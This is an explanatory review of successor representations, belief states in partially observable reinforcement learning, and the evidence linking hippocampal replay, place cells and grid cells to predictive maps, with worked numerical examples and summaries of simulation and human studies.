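# Successor representations and hippocampal replay as models of reinforcement learning under partial observability

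## What must an agent learn when it cannot see the whole state?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, either an animal or a computer program, learns from rewards which actions to take. Its simplest theory assumes that the agent can see everything it needs to predict what happens next. Animals seldom can, a condition called partial observability. A rat in a maze, for example, faces a stretch of wall that looks like several others, smells food it cannot locate exactly, and cannot see around the corner.

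Two ideas from theoretical neuroscience are relevant to how a brain might learn when it cannot observe the whole state. The successor representation is a stored prediction of which situations tend to follow the present one. Hippocampal replay is the rapid reactivation, during rest or sleep, of neural activity that represents a path. Both ideas build on a few concepts from reinforcement learning and some basic findings about the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for places and events depends on.

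### States, rewards and values

The state is everything about the present situation that matters for predicting what follows. In each state the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

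V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in state s and following the policy.

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The sum has a convenient structure. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this to improve an estimate after every single step. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it computes an error δ and shifts its old estimate by a fraction η, the learning rate:

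δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

Suppose V(s) is 0, V(s′) is already 0.8, γ is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the step brings no reward. The error is 0.72, and V(s) rises to 0.072. The agent learns from this step even without a reward because it has reached a state that usually leads to one. It could instead wait until the end of each trial and average the total rewards, but this gives much noisier estimates.

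A weakness of TD learning is that it corrects one estimate using another. When each state has its own table entry, the estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions, as Murphy explains, but they may diverge when a nonlinear function such as a neural network replaces the table. A common refinement is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets one error correct several earlier estimates at once.

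### Stored values or an internal model

TD learning of values is model-free. The agent stores a number for each state, or for each action in each state, and acting takes almost no computation because the agent only compares stored numbers. But these values adapt slowly when the world changes. For example, an agent might learn the values well in a corridor of ten positions with food at the far end, before the experimenter removes the food. On the first run without food, basic TD learning lowers only the value of the last position. On the second run, the correction reaches the position before it. The value of the start begins to fall only on the tenth run.

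A model-based agent learns the transition probabilities and rewards themselves and computes values from them when it needs them. One visit to the empty food site changes one entry in the model, and every value computed afterwards reflects the change. But planning this way takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each step, looking ahead ten steps means considering 1,024 action sequences. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, start from this contrast and place the successor representation between model-based and model-free learning. Brains may not keep the two systems apart. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, cite several lines of evidence that the circuits behind model-based behaviour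 overlap with those thought to carry out TD learning.

Both kinds of agent take the state as given. An agent with a table of values needs the state to look up the right entry, and an agent with a model needs it to start a simulation.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

To drop the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, theorists add an observation, which is whatever the agent senses at one moment. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Vértes and Sahani write as the tuple (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and R is the reward function. O is the set of possible observations, and Z(o|s) is the probability of observing o when the true state is s. The states follow one another exactly as in an MDP, but the agent never sees them.

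What it can do is keep a belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done so far. Take two corridors, A and B, that look the same. The agent has woken up in one of them and has no idea which, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. A certain cue, say a faint smell, is noticeable with probability 0.7 in corridor A and 0.3 in corridor B. The agent notices it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observation and divides by the total:

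P(A | smell) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

If the agent sniffs again and notices the smell, and the two sniffs are independent given the corridor, its belief in A rises to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. If it had not noticed the smell on the second sniff, its belief would have returned to 0.5. The agent uses T to account for movement. If its belief in A is 0.7 and it takes a step with a one-in-ten chance of landing it in the other corridor, that belief becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 before any new observation. Each update therefore has two parts, a prediction and a correction, and the agent can forget the rest of its history because it needs only its last belief, its last action and the new observation.

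An agent loses nothing by acting on its belief state, because the belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict future rewards and future beliefs. The POMDP therefore becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and values and policies are well defined again. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes two problems with this approach. Tracking the belief takes heavy computation in any problem of realistic size, and Bayes' rule needs T and Z, which an agent new to its environment does not know. The agent must therefore learn how states follow one another and what each of them looks like, or find some substitute for that knowledge, as well as learn which actions are worth taking. Sinha and Mahajan use the term "agent state" for any running summary of the past on which an agent bases its actions. The belief state is one example,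 and a window of the last few observations is another that takes much less computation.

### Why the observation will not do as the state

The simplest approach is to treat the current observation as if it were the state. This fails in a T-shaped maze where a light at the foot of the stem shows whether food is at the end of the left or right arm, each equally often. The agent sees the light, walks up the stem, and reaches the junction, where it can no longer see the light. The junction looks the same on every trial, so the agent can't tell from its current observation which way to turn.

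The true state at the junction consists of the agent's position and the side with the food, but the agent observes only its position. If it acts on that observation alone and turns left with probability p, it finds food with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Practice does not help, because each turn gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. TD learning therefore values both turns at 0.5, and from then on the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The learning rule works correctly, but the state description it uses leaves out the side with the food. An agent that remembers the light's signal until it reaches the junction finds the food every time, or 70 per cent of the time if the light is only as reliable as the smell in the corridors. A window of recent observations also works, but only if it reaches back the full length of the stem.

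A belief state also represents how uncertain the agent is, so it can guide the choice between guessing and going back for more information. Observation-based values cannot. Suppose the agent has forgotten the light and going back to look takes ten extra steps. With γ at 0.95, certain food ten steps later is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while guessing now is worth 0.50, so going back is better. At fourteen extra steps, guessing is better.

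### What can be hidden

Models of learning under partial observability differ in what information is hidden from the agent, and a model's success with one kind of hidden information is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

An agent may be unsure of its position because every reading of its coordinates carries random error, as in Vértes and Sahani's simulation of a box with an internal wall. Its belief is then spread over locations around the true one, and narrows as the agent combines successive readings. Small errors can still matter a lot, since two nearby points may lie on opposite sides of the wall and have very different values.

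Different places may look identical, which engineers call perceptual aliasing. Murphy's example is a picture of a door that could belong to many locations, each of which calls for a different action. The agent can tell these places apart only by the route it took or by what it sees next, not by seeing the door more clearly. Its belief about where it is has several separate peaks instead of one. An agent new to the building has a harder problem, because it also does not know how many different doors there are.

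An agent may know its exact position and still not know the state, because it may not know facts about the environment such as which arm contains the food, whether a gate is locked, or how often a lever delivers a reward. These facts often stay fixed while the agent's beliefs about them change. The T-maze is an example, although these kinds of uncertainty overlap. Its junction looks the same on every trial because the fact that differs between trials is out of view.

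### The hippocampus, place cells and replay

Neuroscientists study the hippocampus to answer this question partly because its activity indicates where an animal is. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Researchers can estimate a moving rat's position with good accuracy from the joint activity of a few dozen place cells. When the rat enters an unfamiliar enclosure, the cells quickly form a new arrangement of place fields.

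Place cells also fire when the animal is at rest. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) traces how researchers came to see this as replay. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time and found that pairs of cells with overlapping fields, which fired together while a rat foraged, also fired together during sleep afterwards but not during sleep beforehand. Lee and Wilson then showed that whole sequences recur in sleep, in the order the rat had run through the fields. A typical event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and replays the sequence about twenty times faster than the rat ran it. Most of the events studied coincide with sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast oscillation in the electrical activity of the hippocampus.

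Replay also occurs in waking animals when they pause to eat, groom or choose a path. It can run forward, in the order of the original experience, or in reverse. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, a review, reports that Foster and Wilson discovered reverse replay in rats that had stopped to eat at the end of a track, and that it appeared after a single lap on a new track. The review adds that reverse replay was later recorded during sleep as well. Forward replay is more common before a run, and reverse replay is more common after it. The replayed path may start at the animal's current position or lie elsewhere, even in a different enclosure.

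Newer recordings have qualified several parts of this account. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues, in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* (2021), described replay in rats at the pace of actual movement. Widloski and Foster, in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (2025), searched for smooth decoded paths without requiring a ripple. About a fifth of the replays they found in three rats came with neither a ripple nor a burst of population firing. Forli, Fan and colleagues, in *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (2025), found that roughly 69 per cent of replays in fruit bats depicted flights that began somewhere other than where the bat was resting. Replays of long flights took no longer than replays of short ones, so their speed rose with distance, whereas in rats longer paths tend to take longer to replay.

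Any replay result depends on a statistical procedure. Researchers first measure each cell's place field, then use Bayes' rule to compute which position best explains the spikes in each slice of about 10 milliseconds. They accept an event as replay if the positions form a more orderly path than they get after shuffling the data, and some ways of shuffling make this test too easy to pass. The probabilities in this procedure express the experimenter's uncertainty about what the spikes represent. They don't measure the animal's own belief about where it is, which matters for any claim that the hippocampus carries a belief state.

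### What makes a model neurally plausible

An algorithm that solves a POMDP on a computer may still be useless as an account of the brain. Modellers who call their work neurally plausible usually have three demands in mind, though few models fully meet all three.

Learning signals should be local, because a synapse, the junction between two neurons, can change its strength only according to the activity of those two neurons, chemical traces of their recent activity, and modulatory signals such as dopamine. The classic objection to back-propagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, is that it is not local. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* explains that each change depends on the activity of all the neurons downstream. TD learning can have the same problem. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions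 and computing the successor representation* that the usual TD rule for successor representations needs information about several input neurons to change a single synapse.

A model of the hippocampus should use wiring that anatomists have found. The hippocampus has many recurrent connections, through which its neurons excite one another, so a model can reasonably include them. Anatomical evidence does not support requiring an exact mirror image of every connection.

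A model's timing should also be realistic. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a well-studied form of synaptic change, the order and spacing of two neurons' spikes within a window of milliseconds determine whether their connection strengthens or weakens. But a rat takes seconds to walk from one place to the next. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, treat this gap as a central problem for any theory of how the hippocampus learns to predict. Slower processes may help. In the simulations of *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (2025), networks that learned from error feedback needed eligibility traces lasting seconds.

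Hidden states make this harder. In the corridor example, the last step was to divide by 0.50, the total probability of the smell across both corridors. With a thousand possible states, that total has a thousand terms, and each entry in the belief depends on all of them. If every state had its own neuron, each neuron would need information about the activity of all the others.

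## What does a successor representation compute?

The successor representation was first proposed to help an agent generalise, by determining which other states it should revalue when it learns that one state is valuable. Distance is a poor guide when a wall lies between two nearby positions. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them, and showed how TD learning could build this representation of states.

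The description is a table M with one row and one column for each state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + …], starting in s₀ = s.

The symbol 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Being in s′ now counts as 1, being there after one step counts as γ, and so on. If R(s′) is the expected reward for a time step spent in s′, the value of s is

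V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′.

This is the same value as before, except that the agent adds up its future rewards state by state instead of moment by moment.

Suppose a chain has three states: A leads to B, B leads to C, and the run ends after C. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, A's row in the successor matrix M is (1, 0.5, 0.25), because the agent is in A now, in B one step later and in C two steps later. The rows for B and C are (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). A reward of 8 at C makes A worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the experimenter moves that reward to B, A is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. The agent has to learn that the reward has moved, but it doesn't have to relearn M.

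Papers differ in whether they count the present state. *Predictive representations*, a review by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), leaves it out, so its row for A would be (0, 1, 0.5).

### Learning the table or calculating it

The expected visits to a state j, starting from s, are one visit if s is j, plus γ times the expected visits to j from whichever state comes next. Values have the same structure, so the same kind of TD rule works. After a step from s to s′, the agent updates every entry in row s:

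M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)], for every state j.

A successor representation learner computes one error per state at each step, whereas a value learner computes only one error. Suppose the agent in the chain starts with 1 in each state's own entry and 0 elsewhere, and η is 0.1. On the first run, M(A, B) and M(B, C) both rise to 0.05. M(A, C) stays at 0 because M(B, C) was still 0 when the agent left A. On the second run, M(A, C) rises to 0.0025. The predictions spread backwards slowly, as values do in basic TD learning, but the agent needs no reward to learn them.

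A successor representation model learns the rewards separately from the successor matrix M. The simplest method is to keep a running average of the reward in each state. Russek and colleagues instead use the ordinary reward-prediction error δ to adjust a weight for each state. This can give usable values even while M is still inaccurate.

An agent that knows the one-step transition probabilities can calculate M without this practice. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that s′ follows s under the policy. Multiplying the table T by itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead, a third multiplication gives three steps ahead, and so on. Therefore

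M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is a geometric series. Multiplying it by γT gives the same series without its first term, so M − γTM = I, and

M = (I − γT)⁻¹.

In the chain, T has two non-zero entries, for A to B and B to C. T² has one, for A to C, and T³ has none because the run is over. Adding I, 0.5T and 0.25T² gives the three rows above. If runs never end, every row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95.

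*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) compares the successor matrix M with personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that originally ranked pages for Google. In personalised PageRank, an imaginary surfer follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to a chosen page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If α equals γ and the surfer restarts at s, the scores are row s of M multiplied by 1 − γ. For example, if two pages link only to each other and α is 0.5, the first row of M is (4/3, 2/3). Halving it gives the surfer's shares of time, 2/3 and 1/3.

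Retrieval programs use personalised PageRank to find documents that connect to a query only through several links. Millidge therefore proposes that the hippocampus supports both memory retrieval and navigation by computing this one quantity. The algebra shows that this is possible but is not evidence that the hippocampus does it. Millidge also likens the restart page to a reward, but this match is looser. The surfer's time spreads forward along links from the restart page, while value spreads backward from a reward, so the two calculations agree only if transitions are equally likely in both directions. The equivalence also applies to a single fixed policy and does not help an agent find a better one.

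### Features instead of states

With S states, M has S² entries. A grid of 100 positions needs 10,000 numbers, against 100 for a table of values, and a state with continuous coordinates has no finite table at all. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues addressed this in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by predicting features of states instead of the states themselves. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, its successor features are

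ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], starting in s₀ = s.

When the reward is linear in the features, so that R(s) = φ(s)·w for some weights w, the value is V(s) = ψ(s)·w. The TD rule is the same, with φ(s) replacing the indicator 1(s = j). If each state has its own feature, ψ equals M.

Suppose the chain has water at B and C, and food at C only. Listing water first, the features are (0, 0) at A, (1, 0) at B and (1, 1) at C, so

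ψ(A) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.75, 0.25).

An agent values A at 6 when it is thirsty, with weights (8, 0), and at 2 when it is hungry, with weights (0, 8). It can switch between thirst and hunger, the kind of change Barreto and colleagues had in mind, without relearning ψ. In a grid of 100 positions, these two features would need 200 stored numbers instead of 10,000.

Which rewards the agent can't express depends on its features. Both features are zero at A, so no weights can express a reward there. Barreto and colleagues point out that linearity excludes no reward in principle, since the reward itself could be one of the features. That doesn't help an agent that must choose its features before it knows the rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) raises this point about agents that face one task after another, because the guarantees for successor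 features assume that future rewards fit a shared set of features.

### Latent learning and the detour

Two of the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments are good tests of a successor representation. In latent learning, an animal explores a maze without reward and only later discovers where the food is. In the detour task, a barrier blocks a familiar route. Russek and colleagues simulated both in a 10-by-10 grid with γ = 0.95. Their agents experienced each change only where it happened, then had to choose a route from the starting position without further practice.

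The first agent, SR-TD, learns M by the TD rule. In the latent-learning task, it first took 25,000 random steps through the maze. It then started 20 times at a position with a reward of 10, so it learned about the reward without walking there from elsewhere. The values it computed led along the shortest path from the start to the reward. An agent that learned ordinary values and looked one step ahead failed, because it had learned nothing about the paths to the reward.

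SR-TD succeeded because it had already learned from random steps how many visits to the rewarded position to expect from every other position, and lacked only the reward. The resulting values are for an agent that keeps moving at random, so they are lower than the values of walking straight to the food. They still rank the positions usefully, since a randomly moving agent will probably reach the food sooner if it starts nearby. Carvalho and colleagues regard such values as a first guess that improves as the agent updates its policy.

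In the detour task, the agent explored for 10,000 steps and then made five runs from the start to a reward. A wall then blocked the route. The agent learned about the wall by taking a single step from the position beside it, repeated 40 times. Back at the start, the SR-TD agent still headed for the wall.

It failed because the TD rule changes only the row of the state the agent just left. The position beside the wall lost its predictions of what lay beyond, but the positions further back kept theirs. The same thing happens in the chain if a barrier ends the run at B and the agent learns this by starting at B. Row B changes from (0, 1, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0), while row A remains (1, 0.5, 0.25). With a reward of 8 at C, the agent still values A at 2, although the true value is now 0.

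SR-TD also could not work out the correction from what it has stored, because M does not record the individual steps. With γ at 0.5, an entry of 0.25 could mean a visit is certain in two steps or has a 50% chance of happening in one. Row A does not record that the path to C goes through B. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates and other settings, and SR-TD failed the detour with all of them.

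Their second agent, SR-MB, stores the one-step table T and recalculates M from it before each decision. After the agent meets the wall, one row of T changes, and the recalculated M changes for every position whose route ran through that point. In the chain, setting T(B, C) to 0 changes row A of M to (1, 0.5, 0), and the value of A falls to 0 immediately. SR-MB solved both tasks, but it loses much of the speed that made the successor representation attractive. To value a position in this grid, SR-TD multiplies one row of M by the rewards, which takes 100 multiplications. To recalculate M, SR-MB inverts a 100-by-100 matrix, which takes on the order of a million operations by standard methods.

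The detour task counts against SR-TD as a model of animals only if animals can solve it under the same conditions, and the evidence that they can is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Russek and colleagues describe Tolman's original detour results as mixed. In many later studies, the animals reached the barrier from the usual start, so they could have corrected their predictions for the whole route by walking it. The human evidence is clearer, but also mixed. In one changing maze, SR-TD fitted people's choices poorly compared with model-based planning. In another experiment, people adapted less well to changed transitions than to changed rewards, as one would expect if they relied partly on stored successor predictions.

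### The policy inside the predictions

SR-MB has its own weakness because T combines what each action does with how often the agent has chosen that action in the past. M therefore also depends on the policy, and can depend on it strongly. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the expected discounted number of visits to one position on the way to the goal is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the best policy.

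Russek and colleagues designed a third task, policy revaluation, to expose the problem. The agent made 20 runs to a reward of 10, alternating between two starting points. It then started in another part of the maze, where it learned of a reward of 20. From one of the two original starting points, SR-MB kept choosing the smaller reward. Its past choices had led away from the new reward's location, so even a freshly calculated M predicted almost no visits there.

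A successor representation learned under an old policy can misvalue states that lead to later choices. Suppose an agent at a fork, F, turns left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise. Each branch ends after one step, and γ is 0.5. The left end holds a reward of 8, and a reward of 20 has just appeared at the right end. Under the old policy, F is worth 0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.6. At an earlier junction, the agent must choose between F and a state G that is worth 6. It picks G, although F would be worth 10 if the agent turned right there. If the agent were already at F, it would compare the two ends directly and turn right.

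A full model-based planner avoids this limit by assuming the best action at every later step. Russek and colleagues did not allow SR-MB to do so because they assumed that the brain predicts states in the cortex or hippocampus and attaches rewards to them afterwards, in the striatum. The stage that calculates M would then have no information about which actions are best. Without this anatomical assumption, an agent could alternate between recalculating M and improving its policy until neither changed, a standard method called policy iteration. Russek and colleagues' third agent, SR-Dyna, updates its predictions by replaying stored steps and can pass all three tests if it replays enough of them.

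| Agent | Reward appears (latent learning) | Route closes (detour) | Better reward off the usual route (policy revaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD values with one step of look-ahead | fails | fails | fails |
| SR-TD | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-MB | passes | passes | fails |
| Full model-based planning | passes | passes | passes |

Barreto and colleagues deal with policy dependence by storing successor features for several policies. Given new reward weights, the agent values each available action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value, a rule they call generalised policy improvement. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy when the values are exact. If the values may be wrong by up to ε, it may fall short by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ is 0.95. They also showed that the policy is close to optimal if the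 new weights are close to those of a task the agent has already solved. At the fork, an agent that had stored both a left-turning and a right-turning policy would value F at 10 and choose correctly. The stored policies would not help it with a goal that none of them reached.

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, try to make the predictions less sensitive to the policy. They count expected visits under a policy that chooses among single steps and options. An option is a longer course of action with its own stopping rule, such as walking through a doorway into the next room. When the goal moves, the best single steps change but the routes between rooms stay useful, so predictions built from options should change less.

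Yu and Lengyel trained agents in a grid of four connected rooms to reach one goal and then a second goal from the same start. The ordinary successor matrix changed drastically between the two goals. The hierarchical matrix changed significantly less, and agents that used it adapted to the second goal more efficiently. Agents with either matrix could choose the same options as actions, so access to options does not explain the difference. Generalised policy improvement worked better still when Yu and Lengyel combined it with their representation. Their transfer tests used small mazes whose layout stayed the same, so they don't show whether the method would help when a route closes.

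Another approach changes the problem so that the best values are easier to calculate. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes an agent that is penalized for departing from a default policy. The best values then follow from a linear equation, which can be solved with a matrix much like M. For example, suppose a fork has rewards of 8 and 20 at its ends, a reward of −1 for passing through it, and no discounting. If the default policy takes each branch half the time, the fork is worth 13 under that policy. With the penalty weight set to 1, the linear equation gives about 18.3, which is close to the 19 that an agent would get if it could choose without a penalty.

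This matrix is the default representation. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) derived a TD rule for learning it and described when it can be reused after rewards change, in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. If rewards change only at terminal states, where runs end, the matrix still gives the best values under the modified problem. If they change at other states, the agent has to relearn the matrix, because those rewards are built into it. A successor representation can handle a reward change in any state, but it gives only the value of the old policy.

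The default representation is as large as M, but *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) reduces it to one entry for each pair of a non-terminal and a terminal state. In a maze of 100 states, 4 of them terminal, that makes 384 entries instead of 10,000. The smaller table still gives the best values for any choice of terminal rewards, again under the modified problem.

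Like stored values, all these tables fail at the junction of the T-maze if the agent uses the junction's appearance as its state, because one row then has to represent two situations. Suppose the agent always turns left and γ is 0.5. Its expected discounted visits to the food are 0.5 when the food is on the left and 0 otherwise, but the TD rule's estimate settles around the average, 0.25.

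## What evidence places a successor representation in the hippocampus?

The successor matrix M began as a tool for algorithms, which do not specify where an agent stores it. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells store it. In their account, each place cell represents one position s′, and its firing rate while the animal is at s is proportional to M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. The traditional view is instead that a place cell signals that the animal is currently in the cell's place field.

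A row of M then gives the activity of the whole population when the animal is in one position. A column gives the activity of one cell across all positions, which is its place field. In the chain of A, B and C with γ at 0.5, the column for C is (0.25, 0.5, 1), so the cell for C fires weakly at A, more at B and most at C.

In an open space the two views are hard to tell apart. If a rat wanders along a long track, stepping left or right with equal probability, and γ is 0.8, the successor representation predicts that a cell's firing rate halves with each position from the centre of its field in either direction. This looks much like the rounded fields researchers usually record. The views make different predictions when the rat has a habitual route, a wall blocks its way, or a reward changes where it spends its time. Stachenfeld and colleagues tested these cases against published recordings.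 In nearly all their simulations the agent knew its position exactly, so the comparisons are relevant to what the hippocampus stores but provide little evidence about how it handles hidden states.

### Routes, walls and rewards

If the rat on the track always runs to the right, a cell fires at 0.8 of its peak rate one position before the centre of its field, at 0.64 two positions before, and not at all once the rat has passed. The field stretches backwards, against the direction of travel, because the rat can expect to reach the centre only while approaching it. In 2000, Mehta and colleagues recorded place fields that were symmetric on a new track and became skewed in this way as rats ran it repeatedly in one direction. When Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated a policy that moved right 90 per cent of the time, the columns of M had a similar skew. The skew is good evidence that place cells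 predict something, but it does little to identify what, because the match was qualitative and any mechanism that linked each position to the ones before it would also stretch fields backwards.

Walls bend the columns of M because an agent on one side of a wall seldom reaches the other side soon. Alvernhe and colleagues placed clear barriers in a detour maze modelled on Tolman's and found that place fields near the barrier changed much more than distant ones. The simulated fields did the same, since discounting keeps the effect of a barrier local. But a field would also bend around a wall if it depended on walking distance instead of straight-line distance, or if it were driven by boundary vector cells, neurons that respond to a wall at a particular distance and direction. In *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment*, place fields changed only in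 the part of the maze that the experimenters altered, and the changes that followed a new shape fitted models that use strong boundary inputs and involve no prediction.

Rewards are not part of M, but they affect it through the policy. Hollup and colleagues trained rats to swim around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The platform's segment contained the most place field centres, followed by the segment just before it. Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated an agent that circled in one direction and lingered near the platform. Its cells fired more around the platform, and their fields stretched back into the preceding segment. The simulation also produced larger fields near the platform, whereas Hollup and colleagues had found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues concede that their account of reward is incomplete.

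Other cells may contribute to the crowding. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A Dedicated Population for Reward Coding in the Hippocampus*, described "reward cells" whose fields moved whenever the hidden reward moved. The same cells marked the reward in a second environment, even though the fields of the surrounding place cells had rearranged. A cell that stands for a fixed position should not behave like this. A defender of the successor representation could argue that these cells might instead predict a feature, such as "reward here", but that would be a claim about successor features, which differs from the original claim about positions.

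More recent recordings show reward signals moving earlier in time. *Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus* reports that, over weeks, the share of neurons tuned to reward fell in mice, while activity related to the animal's choice and its approach to the reward grew. Individual neurons that first fired at the reward shifted their firing towards those earlier periods.

This fits a successor representation poorly, though it looks like one at first. Every column of M is largest at its own state, because discounting reduces the count when the agent still has to get there. A cell for the reward site could therefore start firing earlier, but it should still fire most at the reward. Leaving the present state out of the count, as Carvalho and colleagues do, moves the peak by only one step and turns the column for C into (0.5, 1, 0). Stachenfeld and colleagues found that if the agent is unsure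 of its position, its predictions blur together and the peak drifts towards the middle of a lopsided field. That might explain a modest shift, though probably not a move all the way from the reward to the choice. According to NetEase News, the researchers who recorded the mice modelled the shift as ordinary TD learning of values, in which errors spread backwards from the reward and move the place fields with them. The recordings are strong evidence that hippocampal activity comes to anticipate reward, but the model that reproduced them has no successor matrix.

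### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that together form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that they hold a compressed version of M, made from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix rescales without changing its shape. If v is an eigenvector of the one-step table T, so that Tv = λv, each further step multiplies v by another λ, and

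Mv = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …)v = v / (1 − γλ).

Every eigenvector of T is therefore an eigenvector of M. The discount factor γ changes only how much each one contributes to M. For random wandering around a ring of twelve positions, the eigenvectors are waves. The wave that rises and falls once around the ring has λ = 0.87, and the wave that repeats every four positions has λ = 0. At γ = 0.9, M multiplies the broad wave by about 4.5 and the narrow one by 1. At γ = 0.5, the factors are about 1.8 and 1. Long-range predictions consist mainly of broad waves, so an agent can smooth a noisy, half-learned M by rebuilding it from those waves alone, without smearing predictions across walls as ordinary blurring would.

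In a two-dimensional room, many of the successor representation's eigenvectors look like grid-cell fields once negative values are set to zero. They also depend on the room's shape, because walls limit which steps are possible. Krupic and colleagues had found that grids line up consistently with the walls of a square room but vary in orientation in a round one. They had also found that grids differ more between the two halves of a trapezoid than between the two halves of a square. The eigenvectors reproduced both results, and they repeated across alternate arms of a hairpin maze, as recorded grids do.

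One mismatch is that in rectangular rooms the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, while real grids keep nearly the same spacing in every direction. As a fix, Stachenfeld and colleagues point to work by Dordek and colleagues, who obtained more uniform, more hexagonal patterns by forbidding negative values and no longer requiring the components to be orthogonal.

Even a perfect match between grid cells and the eigenvectors of the successor matrix M could not show that the brain stores a successor representation. The transition matrix T has the same eigenvectors, so the same grids would also be consistent with a model-based agent that stored only single steps. Dordek and colleagues also derived grids from simulated Gaussian place fields with no prediction built in. The grid results still support the idea that the brain compresses a map of which places connect.

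### Human choices after something changes

Behaviour offers a sharper test because an agent that learns M by TD should adapt when a distant reward changes but not when a distant transition does, as the simulations of latent learning and detours showed. Momennejad and colleagues looked for this pattern in people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017).

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* models behaviour in the task and describes its design. Participants first learned two three-stimulus sequences, each leading to a different reward. They then saw each sequence only from its second stimulus onward. In the reward condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the transition condition, the third stimuli were swapped, each keeping its old reward. Either change reverses which opening stimulus leads to the better reward. Finally, participants chose between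 the opening stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

A full planner should reverse its preference whether the rewards or the transitions change, and an agent with stored values should not reverse it in either case. An agent with a stored M should reverse it only when the rewards change. Mehrotra and Dubé (2023) report in *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* that participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. This result rules out pure planning with equally good knowledge of rewards and transitions, but a planner that learned new rewards faster than new transitions would show the same gap.

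Policy revaluation, in which a better reward appears off the usual route, can separate these explanations. A planner that learns transitions slowly should pass this test because only a reward changes, whereas a successor representation learned from the person's own choices should fail, as SR-TD and SR-MB did. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) included this test in a preregistered online study of 520 people. Each participant learned the best of four paths through a ten-state environment, encountered a change while starting from a later state, and then chose again from the beginning.

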